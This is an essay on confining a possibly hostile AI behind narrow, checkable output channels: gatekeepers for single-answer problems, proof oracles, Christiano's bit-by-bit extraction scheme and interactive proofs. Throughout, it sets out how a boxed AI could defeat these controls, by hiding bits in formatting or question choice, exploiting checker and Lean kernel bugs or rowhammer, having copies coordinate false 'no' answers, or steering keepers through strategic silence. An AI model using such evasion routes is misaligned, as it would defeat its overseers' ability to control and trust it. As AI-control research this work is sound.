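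The results were slightly more encouraging with another small model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B, in place of Haiku. Opus's answers beat self-answering on all seven benchmarks tested, but only by 0.5 to 2.2 points. As of December 2026, there seems to be no independent replication.

All the benchmarks have answers that a program can check. The researchers expect quite different results on open-ended work such as giving advice, where there is no single correct answer for the questions to help identify.

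### Other ways for models to share what they know

Some of the gap between two models remains even when the stronger one can send the weaker one text of any length. In *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026), strong models wrote plans for weaker models programming graphics processors. The weaker models improved but generally still did worse than the strong ones. Some of what Haiku failed to recover may therefore reflect its own limits, which a wider channel wouldn't have fixed.

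The content of feedback can still matter a great deal. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), models translated English requirements into a formal language for timing rules. Their accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 points higher when they were told what was wrong with a translation than when they were told only that it was wrong and to try again. A yes-or-no channel can carry that kind of detail only if the question already names the suspected fault.

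Two models can also exchange probabilities, which worked better than unlimited text in a maze task in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026). Pairs that used text almost always failed, although one of the models solved more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole maze. A narrow channel can therefore help models that would lose track in long messages, although a single maze task is weak evidence.

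In *Latent Bridge* (2026), as in the ten-question design, a large model reads the prompt and a small one writes all the text. But the large model passes the small one its internal states, which are long lists of numbers, so the channel is wide and people can't read what goes through it. The design saves computing time but would be a poor way to confine the large model.

### If the stronger model can't be trusted

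Opus was trying to help in all these experiments. Keepers who use a confined AI this way have to consider what it could do if it were trying to harm them.

The AI couldn't persuade its readers in its own words, because they would read only Haiku's text, which is an advantage over a text-only restriction. It could only choose among the 1,024 revisions that Haiku would write, one for each possible set of answers. A commenter on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* who works on such protocols with Redwood Research argued that it would be extremely hard for an untrusted model to make a trusted one insert a backdoor into a program this way.

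That seems right for an elaborate backdoor, but a simple flaw might take only one bit. If Haiku asks, "Does this function need to check the length of its input?", a false "no" could leave a common security hole in the program. A card that always read "no" would do the same, so limiting the number of bits gives little protection here. Keepers would have to test Haiku's code as carefully as if the AI had written it.

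Sabotage would be even easier. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told a chemistry model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. A hostile adviser could make a model like this less accurate than it would be without advice.

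Rinberg suggests that when ten questions aren't enough for the small model to recover the answer, the large model should detect this and send a full compressed answer instead. This makes sense for protecting the weights from thieves, but an untrusted AI could send text whenever it wanted by reporting a failure. For confinement, the keepers or a trusted program would have to count the longer answer's bits and decide when to allow it.

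### Models in layers

Rinberg also proposes repeating the arrangement in layers. The strongest model is at the centre and has the strictest output limit. It answers yes-or-no questions from a weaker model in the next layer, which answers questions from a still weaker one, and the outermost model writes the text that people read. If each layer receives ten bits from the one inside it, the central model can't send people more than ten bits, however many layers there are.

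Such a system would lose much of the central model's ability. With Opus's help, Haiku solved about 21% of the problems that only Opus had solved before. If every layer did equally well, two layers would preserve solutions to between 4% and 5% of the problems that only the central model could solve. Rinberg adds that errors must at least be detectable before anyone builds such a system, because an undetected failure would be unacceptable in most sensitive settings. Haiku currently presents a revised solution in the same way whether or not the questions helped.

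His main reservation is that layers are useful only if more capable models are also more dangerous. If they are, a middle layer can have a looser limit than the centre because its model could do less harm. But if every model above some level of ability is as dangerous as possible, each of them needs the strictest limit, and the extra layers may add little.

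## Questions with a single checkable correct answer

A bit budget is based on every message that would fit through the channel, so any long answer counts as risky. This is too strict when a question has only one correct answer and a program can check it, because the AI then has no choice about the answer's content, however long it is.

Suppose the keepers ask for the two prime factors of 8,633 in ascending order. The only correct answer is 89 and 97, and a gatekeeper program can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers. If the AI sends 83 and 103, the program gets 8,549 and blocks the answer. The order matters because if the program also accepted 97 and 89, the AI could send one bit by choosing between the two orders.

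### Length and discretion

An AI's discretion on a question is log2 of the number of different outputs it could get past the checks. Only one answer passes for 8,633, so the AI has log2 1 = 0 bits of discretion over the answer's content. It can also stay silent, which makes two possible outcomes and brings the total to one bit.

When a question has only one correct answer, a longer answer doesn't give the AI more discretion. RSA-896 is a 270-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge to codebreakers. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, factored it on 19 September 2026 using Claude and idle graphics processors. Weis's *RSA-896* (2026) gives the two factors, each 135 digits long.

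The smaller prime factor of RSA-896 takes up 448 bits, enough for 56 characters of ordinary text. A bit budget that large would allow about 7 × 10^134 different messages, and the bound on the risk of disaster would guarantee nothing. But only one of those messages is the factor, and the gatekeeper blocks all the others, so the AI can only give the factor or stay silent. It couldn't send its keepers a 56-character instruction instead.

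The answer to "Is this reactor design safe?" is much shorter, but it can't be checked, so the keepers would accept a false "yes" as readily as a true one. With the factors, the AI can't give a false answer undetected. The keepers receive the same digits that a reliable program would eventually have printed by trying every possible divisor, so the AI's goals don't affect the content of the answer.

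### A gatekeeper for problems with one answer

The UP gatekeeper is a design that applies this idea to a whole class of problems. It works in five steps:

1. The keepers close every output channel except one, which runs through a gatekeeper program that they have formally proved correct.
2. They give the gatekeeper a problem, a rule for checking answers, and a proof that no more than one answer can satisfy the rule.
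3. The gatekeeper checks the proof. If the proof is valid, it passes the problem to the AI.
4. The AI sends an answer, and the gatekeeper applies the rule.
5. Exactly one hour after the start, so that timing carries no message, the gatekeeper releases the answer if it passed, or a fixed notice if it didn't.

UP is a class of yes-or-no problems from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems take. Each problem in UP has a quick checking program that reads a certificate, a piece of data offered as proof that the answer is "yes". The program accepts exactly one certificate if the answer is "yes" and none if it is "no". "Quick" means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. The better-known class NP is the same except that a "yes" answer can have one or more valid certificates.

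For example, the keepers could ask, "Does 8,633 have a prime factor below 90?" The certificate is the full list of prime factors in ascending order, 89 and 97. The gatekeeper checks that both are prime, that their product is 8,633 and that one of them is below 90. The proof in step 2 is easy because mathematicians have already proved that every whole number above 1 has exactly one set of prime factors. The gatekeeper releases the certificate, so the keepers learn the factors as well as the "yes".

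A problem can have only one answer and still be hard. In 1986, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved that if a quick program could solve every logic puzzle with at most one solution, quick programs that make random choices could solve every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think that is impossible. Some problems that fit the gatekeeper's rule should therefore be hard enough to justify using a very capable AI.

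### Reporting only that a proof exists

A UP gatekeeper can't release mathematical proofs, because a theorem that has one proof has infinitely many. The AI could hide a message in its choice of variable names, the order of the steps or the unnecessary steps it adds. A yes-or-no proof oracle solves this by keeping the proof inside. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue about how to make an oracle safe, describes this design. People choose the theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the standard axioms of set theory. A verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and thermite then destroys the verifier.

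A yes-or-no proof oracle can keep a great deal of information inside. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computer-checkable proof of that theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, a language for writing such proofs. At 40 characters a line, the file would be about 520 MB, and the oracle would output a single bit instead. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wrote out its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, entirely in Lean. If that solution had come from a yes-or-no oracle, mathematicians would know that the theorem was true but would have learned nothing about why.

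An output of 1 is informative because the AI can't get it without a valid proof. A 0 could mean that the theorem is false, that no proof exists, or that the AI didn't find or didn't send one. Keepers who want to know whether the theorem is false have to submit its negation as a separate question.

The oracle can also deliver a long answer one bit at a time. A commenter on Arbital suggested asking whether a problem has a solution that starts with 1, then whether it has one that starts with 0. In binary, 89 is 1011001, so the keepers could find it digit by digit in seven rounds. The smaller factor of RSA-896 would take 448 rounds, or nearly 19 days at one hour per round. A UP gatekeeper could release the whole factor after one hour, giving the AI one chance to stay silent instead of at least 448.

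### Why the answer should be safe

The safety argument for the UP gatekeeper has four premises:

1. Only one answer is correct.
2. The checker accepts only that answer.
3. The AI has no other channel to the outside.
4. The correct answer does no harm when people learn it.

If all four are true, no answer the AI gives can do harm, however intelligent or hostile the AI is.

The proof that only one answer is correct has to cover the answer's exact text as well as its mathematical value. The strings "89", "089" and "89" followed by a space stand for the same number, but they are three different messages. If the AI can add 0 to 15 spaces, it can send 4 extra bits. The gatekeeper can prevent this by reading the number and printing its own copy in a standard form.

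The AI must not choose the question either. Suppose the keepers let it write the program that picks which number to factor. The AI could encode a message as a string of digits and adjust the last few until the number was prime, since about one in 310 numbers of 448 bits is prime. It would then multiply this prime by a larger one and have its program pick the product. The only correct answer would be the pair of factors the AI had chosen. The sceptic in Arbital's dialogue similarly objects that letting the oracle suggest theorems would give it a rich output channel again.

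Nobody can fully prove that the AI has no other channel. A proof about the gatekeeper's code doesn't cover the hardware that runs it. On some memory chips, a program can flip bits in another program's memory by rapidly reading nearby cells. An AI on the same computer might use this to change the gatekeeper's verdict. Running the gatekeeper on a separate machine would prevent that attack, but not signals sent through heat or power use.

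### Checkers that read hostile input

A checker for factors needs only a few lines of code, but a checker for mathematical proofs is much more complicated. Lean relies on a small central program, the kernel, to check each step. Within a week in July 2026, the Lean project fixed two bugs that could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean (2026). An attacker could exploit that bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel, so it didn't affect the procedure the project recommends for suspicious proofs.

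The other bug did affect that procedure, as Lean (2026) acknowledged. Ramana Kumar had used AI to help produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the kernel failed to check part of a definition. The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because an unrelated bug let it accept the part the kernel had not checked.

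Using two checkers still helps. If each has a one in ten chance of containing a bug the AI can exploit, and the chances are independent, the chance that both do is one in a hundred. The benefit disappears if the checkers share their mistakes. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because that part of its design was copied from the kernel.

In September, Trail of Bits described another bug, outside the kernel, that made Lean mark an absurdly short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found similar bugs in many other proof assistants.

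Opening a proof can be dangerous even if the kernel is perfect, because a Lean file can contain code that runs while the computer prepares the proof for checking. Lean's manual warns that a malicious file can take over the machine, which would make any later check meaningless. For high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", the manual recommends a tool called comparator. It prepares the proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data and checks the data outside the sandbox. It also confirms that the AI has proved the theorem it was asked to prove and not an easier one.

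Users of comparator still have to trust the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware, as Lean acknowledges. They also must not compile the AI's file before running comparator, because that could alter the trusted file that states the theorem, according to the instructions copied on Ecosyste.ms.

Sarma and Hay worry about a related weakness in computer algebra systems, which solve equations and work out integrals but don't usually prove their results. A flaw in one of these systems that does little harm in ordinary use could help a more general AI give its users answers that are hard to verify. Sarma and Hay therefore favour connecting these systems to theorem provers, so that each result comes with a proof.

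Even a simple, verified checker depends on the software beneath it. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a Claude agent ran a compression program more than 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the code Lean had verified. But a 156-byte file could crash an unverified part of the program, and the agent also found a memory error in the runtime, the software every Lean program runs on. The runtime added 24 to a number close to 2^64, where the computer's arithmetic starts again from zero, so it set aside about 23 bytes for a far larger amount of data.

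A similar mistake in a factoring checker would let the AI choose almost all of its output. Suppose the checker multiplies the two factors but compares only the last 64 bits of the product with RSA-896. The AI could then send almost any odd number as the first factor and calculate a second to match, leaving nearly all of the first factor's 448 bits for a message. The same bug would do less damage in a yes-or-no proof oracle, which would output one false bit. That would still be serious if the keepers relied on the theorem, for example as proof that their reactor's control software can't fail.

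### Correct answers that are dangerous to know

The checks don't protect against answers that are dangerous because they are true. RSA encryption protects messages using numbers like RSA-896, and according to Scientific American, finding the factors of such a number amounts to decrypting the messages. If the keepers ask for the factors of a number that a bank uses, anyone who sees the correct answer can read the bank's messages. The numbers in use today are much larger than RSA-896, and as of September 2026 Ivezic considered 2,048-bit numbers still too large for ordinary computers to factor, though a much more capable AI might find a way.

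A one-bit answer can also be dangerous. If a yes-or-no proof oracle confirms that there is a method for breaking a widely used cipher in a few hours, attackers will know that the method is worth looking for. Cryptographers already treat some true results as hazardous. CoinGape's *Anthropic's Claude-Found Cryptography Breakthrough Won't Affect RSA, Says Nadim Kobeissi* describes an independent panel of 21 cryptographers that advises on how to disclose major code-breaking results.

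This danger depends on the AI's ability and the keepers' choice of question, not on whether the AI is hostile, because an honest AI would give the same factors. The keepers can therefore vet a question by considering what would happen if a completely trustworthy source answered it. This is easier than vetting free text because they usually know what kind of answer to expect, such as the factors of a particular number. But they may not know everything the answer could be used for.

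### A sudoku, a chess position and a forecast

A sudoku with 30 of its 81 squares filled in leaves 51 for the AI to complete. With nine possible digits per square, the AI's answer contains about 162 bits, but if the puzzle has only one solution, the AI can't choose any of those bits. The checker confirms that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the original 30 digits haven't changed. Without the second check, the AI could send any of the 6.7 × 10^21 completed sudoku grids, which would let it choose about 72 bits.

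The checker can't tell from a completed grid whether the puzzle has another solution. A computer can find out by searching every possibility, but the search also finds the solution, so the keepers no longer need the AI. Factoring avoids this problem because a theorem proves that every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorization. For a puzzle too large to search, the keepers would need a proof of uniqueness from the person who designed it, or from an AI whose proof they check and discard.

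In a chess position where three different moves each force checkmate on White's next turn, a correct answer is a single move. That is much shorter than a factor of RSA-896, but it gives the AI more discretion because all three moves pass the check. By choosing among them, the AI can send log2 3, or about 1.58 bits, and exactly 2 bits if it can also stay silent. A yes-or-no proof oracle would report only that White can force mate, unless the keepers add a rule that leaves one acceptable move.

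A program can easily check the AI's answer to a chess problem that asks for mate in two. If each side has about 30 legal moves, the program has to examine roughly 900 positions for each winning move the AI proposes. For a forced mate in 40, trying every line would mean examining about 10^115 positions. In theory, the program could avoid this by asking the AI many rounds of random questions, which would almost certainly expose a false claim. Only the final verdict would leave the box. Computer scientists have proved that such interactive proofs work for any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. But the AI might have to do far more work to answer the questions than to find the winning move.

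A forecast can have only one correct answer and still be impossible to check when the AI gives it. No program can check today, for example, what the temperature in Paris will be at noon on 1 July next year, to the nearest degree. A gatekeeper that releases any whole number from −10 to 49 lets the AI choose among 60 answers, or about 5.9 bits. If the gatekeeper instead waits to check the answer against a thermometer, the AI loses that freedom, but by then the keepers can read the temperature themselves.

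## Removing the AI's choice when many answers are correct

Most questions worth asking a confined AI have more than one correct answer, so the AI can hide a message in its choice, as it can with mathematical proofs. It can also pick a harmful answer that meets every condition its keepers wrote down. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of a program that correctly predicts how galaxies move but is also a destructive AI.

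### Putting equivalent answers in a standard form

The gatekeeper can remove differences between answers that don't matter, which is called normalisation. Suppose the keepers ask for a set of 20 compounds that meets some condition. The AI can list the same 20 compounds in about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, which lets it send 61 bits. If the gatekeeper sorts the list alphabetically, the order carries no information. In a proof or a program, the gatekeeper can delete comments, rename the variables in order of appearance and impose a fixed layout.

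Equivalent programs are harder to recognise, because two programs can behave identically even if their code looks quite different, and no procedure can detect every such pair. The keepers can instead leave the program in the box and only run queries on it. If it controls a heating system, for example, they enter the temperature and receive the next setting. They never see the code, so it can't carry a message to them. But they must first prove that every equivalent program would give the same reply to each query. They must also release the replies at fixed times, in case one version runs more slowly than another.

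Normalisation doesn't help when the correct answers differ in content. Sorting the compounds removes the AI's choice of order, but the AI still chooses which 20 to list.

### Extracting a proof one bit at a time

Christiano's scheme tries to remove this larger choice too. It requires an AI that cares more about its own reward than about anything it could gain by doing harm, such as one that wants a reward button pressed before a punishment button. For each question, the keepers give a fresh copy of the AI ten minutes to submit a proof to a filter, which reports only whether the proof is valid and has the form they asked for. The keepers press the reward button after a "yes" and the punishment button after a "no".

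The keepers first ask whether a copy of the AI can find a proof one binary digit long, then two digits, and so on until a copy succeeds. Next, they ask for a proof of that length beginning with 0. If the copy fails, they take the first digit to be 1 and move on to the second.

Suppose the shortest valid proofs are 10011 and 10110. The copies fail at lengths 1 to 4 and succeed at length 5. The next five questions go as follows:

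| Can you find a proof that begins with... | Answer | Digits known so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 1 |
| 10 | yes | 10 |
| 100 | yes | 100 |
| 1000 | no | 1001 |
| 10010 | no | 10011 |

The keepers get 10011, which comes first in order among the shortest proofs the copies could find. They have asked ten questions, two for each digit. A proof of 100 digits would need 200 copies of the AI, whereas a program that tried every possible string would have to check about 10^30 of them.

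As with the yes-or-no proof oracle, a copy can't get a "yes" without a valid proof. It can lie only by answering "no", which always leads to punishment. If every copy avoids punishment whenever it can, the AI can't influence which proof comes out. The proof could still be dangerous if most correct answers are. Christiano's example is a world where nearly all cures for cancer would also wipe out humanity.

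Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, asked why, if the keepers could make the AI honest, they couldn't just tell it to give its shortest proof. Christiano replied that they would have to detect a lie to punish it, and they can't tell whether the AI knows a shorter proof. The scheme avoids this problem by punishing every "no", true or false.

Another commenter suggested asking the AI for the shortest proof and a second proof that no shorter one exists. The filter could check both and release only the first. Christiano thought that even a very capable AI probably couldn't do this for a hard theorem. It might prove the theorem but have no manageable way to rule out every shorter proof.

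The scheme is slow. The keepers would need to ask about 8 billion questions to extract the 520 MB Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which would take roughly 158,000 years at ten minutes per question.

### Isolating one solution with random constraints

Christiano also described a much faster version, based on the method behind Valiant and Vazirani's theorem about puzzles with only one solution. The keepers add random constraints until about one solution is left, then let the AI send it in full.

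Each constraint rules out half of all possible strings. For example, the keepers might pick some positions at random and toss a coin to decide whether the number of 1s in those positions must be odd or even. If N solutions exist and the keepers add k constraints, an average of N / 2^k solutions remain. With 16 solutions, the average falls to 8 after one constraint, 4 after two, 2 after three and 1 after four.

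Four constraints leave an average of one of the 16 solutions, but the actual number varies. If each solution survives independently of the others, exactly one is left 38% of the time, none 36% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. The keepers also don't know at the start that there are 16 solutions.

The keepers therefore write a numbered list of constraints and search for the largest number, counting from the first, that the AI can satisfy together. Suppose they have 15 constraints and ask one copy for a solution that meets the first eight, and it fails. The next copy succeeds with four, and two more fail with six and five. The keepers stop at four and ask a final copy for the whole solution. In this example, the search leaves a single solution about 72% of the time. If two remain, the final copy has one bit of discretion. Christiano says a more careful version makes the chance of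 error negligible.

Binary search makes long answers practical. Christiano estimates that a proof a trillion digits long would take about 80 questions, 40 to find its length and 40 to find the number of constraints, because 2^40 is about a trillion. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take about 64 questions, or 11 hours.

### Checking a "no"

In both versions, the filter can check a "yes" but has to accept a "no" without checking it. An interactive proof can let the filter check a "no" too, using the kind of random questioning that could confirm a forced chess mate in 40 moves.

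Take a puzzle with two switches, x and y, each set to 0 or 1, which is solved only when both are 1. The product xy is then 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise, so adding it up over all four settings gives the number of solutions, which is 1. Suppose the AI falsely claims that the number is 0:

1. The checker asks for the total over both values of y, as a formula in x. The true formula is x. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, so the AI has to send a false formula whose values add up to 0, such as 2x − 1.
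2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 7. The AI's formula gives 13, so the AI must now defend the claim that 7y, added up over y = 0 and y = 1, comes to 13. The true total is 7.
3. The AI sends another false formula, such as 7y + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 do add up to 13.
4. The checker picks 5 for y. The AI's formula gives 38, but the checker multiplies 7 by 5 itself, gets 35 and rejects the claim.

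Two different straight lines cross at no more than one point, so the AI's lie goes undetected only if the checker happens to pick that point. This is very unlikely if the checker chooses from a billion numbers. With 100 switches, there are about 10^30 settings, but the checker needs only 100 rounds of questions.

Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, shows that the problems a quick checker can settle by such questioning (IP) are exactly those a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory (PSPACE).

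PSPACE includes the question "Of the shortest proofs of this theorem, which comes first in order?", because a computer could try every string in turn and reuse the same memory. A 2022 design called the IP oracle uses this fact. The AI has to convince the checker that its answer is the first of the shortest proofs, and the questioning stays inside the box. Only one answer can pass, so the AI can't steer the keepers towards another proof. If the AI fails to convince the checker, the failure no longer counts as a "no", and the keepers learn nothing.

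As in the chess problem, one drawback is the extra work for the AI. It may have to add up all 10^30 settings to answer honestly, so an AI that could easily find a proof might be unable to show that the proof was the first.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, work on "doubly-efficient" proofs, which keep the AI's work manageable and the checker's work much smaller. They also address calculations that consult an outside source, such as a person's judgement or the web, which Shamir's theorem doesn't cover. Earlier work, including Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, relied on two AIs arguing against each other. Chen and colleagues object that this requires two equally able AIs, one of them truthful. Confined copies of an AI would be a poor choice for such a debate because they might cooperate.

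No single-AI method can work for every calculation of this kind, because some results depend on every outside answer being right, and the checker would then have to look up every one. Chen and colleagues therefore consider "robust" calculations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the outside answers are wrong. The checker can then rely on spot checks. If a calculation tolerates 1% wrong answers and more than 1% are wrong, 200 random checks will find no errors at most about 13% of the time, however many answers there are. With 600 checks, the chance is at most about 0.2%.

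This approach suits an average rating better than a search for sabotage. If one bad clause would ruin a contract of 10,000 clauses, a single wrong answer can change the verdict, so the calculation is not robust. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority view. If 11 people judge each clause, it takes six wrong answers to pass a bad one, but that is still only six out of 110,000. These people would also have to read clauses the AI wrote, which would give a confined AI a text channel again.

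In Chen and colleagues' other setting, the outside source has a strict algebraic structure, and the checker needs to consult it only once. Any database can be put into this form, though somebody has to do the conversion. The method's guarantee depends on the AI being unable to break a certain kind of cryptography, so it is weaker against a very capable AI. Some of the methods for robust calculations don't need that assumption. Chen and colleagues leave practical tests to future work, along with tasks that nobody can describe as a calculation.

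### Capping the choice that remains

For most practical tasks, keepers can't reduce the correct answers to one, but they can try to limit how much the AI gains by choosing among them. If they can prove that no more than four meaningfully different answers meet the specification, the AI's choice can convey at most 2 bits per answer. That leak might be acceptable if the AI gives only one answer a day.

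When there are too many correct answers to count, the keepers can require the AI to draw one at random, using random numbers they supply. They then try to prove a limit on how far its choices can depart from a neutral draw. The usual measure of this gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits. If there are 1,024 correct answers and the AI always sends the same one, the gap is 10 bits. If it draws evenly from a favourite half of them, the gap is 1 bit.

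This idea is still a sketch, and the computing time probably grows as the permitted leak shrinks. David Dalrymple, who suggested it, guesses that it could limit the leak to about one bit per sentence. A report of 1,000 sentences could then carry about 1,000 hidden bits, which is far too few to leak a model's weights but enough for a harmful instruction of 125 characters.

The measure is also an average, so, like Shannon's measure, it can hide a rare but serious leak. If there are about a million correct answers, an AI that sends the most harmful one 5% of the time and otherwise picks at random has a gap of only about 0.7 bits.

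### Why Christiano withdrew the scheme

Christiano's scheme fails if one copy is willing to accept punishment for the benefit of others. Suppose that, of the two five-digit proofs, 10110 contains a harmful message and 10011 doesn't. The keepers ask one copy for a proof beginning with 100. It could find 10011 but answers "no". The keepers conclude that the proof begins with 101, and they end up with 10110 even if every other copy answers honestly.

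The faster version is even easier to corrupt. With 16 solutions, the copies can falsely answer "no" when asked for solutions that meet four constraints, then two, then one. The keepers conclude that no constraints can be met and let the final copy send any of the 16. Three copies have given up their reward, and the final copy can convey 4 bits through its choice. For a trillion-digit proof, about 40 such lies could let the final copy choose freely among all the proofs of that length.

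The copies can't talk to each other, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, argued in the comments that they might not need to, because each could work out that the others were in the same situation and predict what they would do. In the discussion of *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a commenter called jsteinhardt described a possible plan in which every copy aims for the first proof in order that contains a harmful message, and answers "no" whenever that would help to reach it. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) analyses a related idea, in which an agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will cooperate too.

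Christiano at first defended the scheme. He said he would happily let the copies talk, because the scheme's security depended on their having nothing to offer each other. A copy that lied would suffer the worst outcome it could imagine, and nothing the others did later could make up for that. Another commenter, jimrandomh, added that this was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate. Here, each copy would prefer everyone to be honest.

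That defence depends on what the AI wants. If a freed AI could later press the reward button many times on behalf of the copy that had lied, the sacrifice might be worthwhile. Christiano therefore wanted an AI that cared only about which button was pressed first. But jimrandomh doubted that a real AI's goals would fit this description, since it might find an unforeseen way to undo its punishment after taking over.

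In April 2012, Wei Dai replied with a different objection, based on his post *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. The post describes two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples, and the millionth digit of pi decides which of them controls the universe. The winner can make 10^10 of its own product, or hand over control so that the loser can make 10^20 of the other. Before either knows the digit, both would agree that the winner should hand over control, because a half chance of 10^20 is better than a half chance of 10^10. Dai asks whether the winner should keep to the deal after calculating the digit, when it has nothing left to gain.

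Dai suggested that copies of the AI might make a similar deal before looking for a proof, when none of them knows whether it will be a winner or a loser. Suppose the keepers plan 1,000 questions and the true answer to half of them is "no". If every copy is honest, each starts with a 50% chance of a reward. If one copy's lie would free an AI that could reward all the others, each starts with a 99.9% chance. A copy that chose its policy at that stage would agree to lie if the task fell to it, and might keep to that policy even after discovering that it was the one to be punished.

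*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives a reason it might. An AI that had to write its own decision rules before it could calculate the digit would probably choose rules that made it pay later, even when it could see that it had lost.

Christiano conceded that the scheme "doesn't work". He had already acknowledged that he couldn't prove how a rational AI would behave. For example, it might refuse its reward because it suspected that it was only a simulation and that the real button depended on its refusal. The concession doesn't establish that copies would coordinate in practice. People who discussed Dai's puzzle disagreed about what the winner should do, and some changed their minds. But a safety argument that depends on every copy being selfish isn't sound until that question is settled.

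Jsteinhardt suggested two fixes. The first was to give the copies directly opposed goals, so that one copy would lose whatever another gained from an escape. Goals that merely differ are not enough, since the paperclip and staple makers can still strike a deal. The second was to ask only questions with one correct answer, so that a false "no" could stop the process but not divert it. Interactive proofs offer the same protection for other questions, if the AI can do the extra work.

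### Failures that steer the next question

Even when only one answer can pass, the AI can stay silent, and the keepers can't tell whether it was unable or unwilling to answer. If they respond to silence by asking for something else, the AI can influence what they build. Suppose they want a design for a new kind of battery, and would ask for a fuel cell if that failed and a small reactor if that failed too. An AI that wanted them to build the reactor could stay silent on the first two requests and answer the third. It would then have chosen the project while giving only correct answers.

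Over ten questions, the AI can produce up to 1,024 patterns of success and failure. Copies of the AI that reason alike could choose the same pattern without communicating, as they could in Christiano's scheme.

To counter this, the keepers can replace an AI that seems to be holding back, or give the same problems to several AIs. If one fails on a problem that a weaker one can solve, the keepers have reason to suspect it. This comparison works badly on problems that only the strongest AI could solve, because nobody knows how hard they are. An AI could also hide its refusals by refusing only problems that look difficult.

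The keepers can instead commit to their questions in advance. If they ask for the battery, the fuel cell and the reactor regardless of the results, a failure can't change what they ask next. They must also decide in advance what to do with each combination of results, or the AI could still influence which design they build.

With a fixed list, the keepers can't drop a line of research that has stopped looking useful or follow up a surprising result. A fixed list also rules out Christiano's scheme, in which each question depends on the last answer. A more flexible plan could specify the next question for each possible result, but with ten questions it could need up to 1,023 entries. The keepers would have to vet every path through the plan, including the one a hostile AI would choose.

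## How much useful work has answers that can be checked

The usefulness of a gatekeeper program depends on how much work has answers it can check. A program can check some answers, such as mathematical proofs, as soon as the AI gives them. Others, such as the design of a new drug, need an experiment that may take weeks or years. For most advice and writing, the only check is a person's judgement.

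The best evidence comes from AI systems of 2026, none of which was confined to a narrow channel. They could write text of any length, and some could search the web. Their results show which answers could pass a checker, but don't show whether a confined AI could have produced those answers.

### Proofs and software

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT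 Pro's thinking. Work like this would suit a box, because people can submit one question and wait for the answer without discussing anything with the AI.

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's AI-generated mathematical works came with a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A gatekeeper that accepted only Lean proofs would have blocked more than half of these results. The share with Lean proofs should rise, since OpenAI has promised to add more as it obtains them.

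The other results are ordinary mathematical prose, which experts have to read. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after a day because a sign error invalidated a central argument and a construction that two of the papers had taken from the third. It also revised 14 others (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Lean would have rejected the faulty argument. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models because it doesn't matter if the model makes something up. The checker rejects the proof, and the model has to try again. This holds as long as the checker has no bugs the AI can exploit.

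Programs can also check proofs about software. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says this project took a few weeks.

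The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if it crashes. Anthropic turned what each test checked for into a precise statement that, for all inputs under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or the failure of an assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, and the small kernel of a proof assistant called Rocq checked them. Proofs can catch bugs that tests miss. For example, one bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and over 2 GB of memory, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*.

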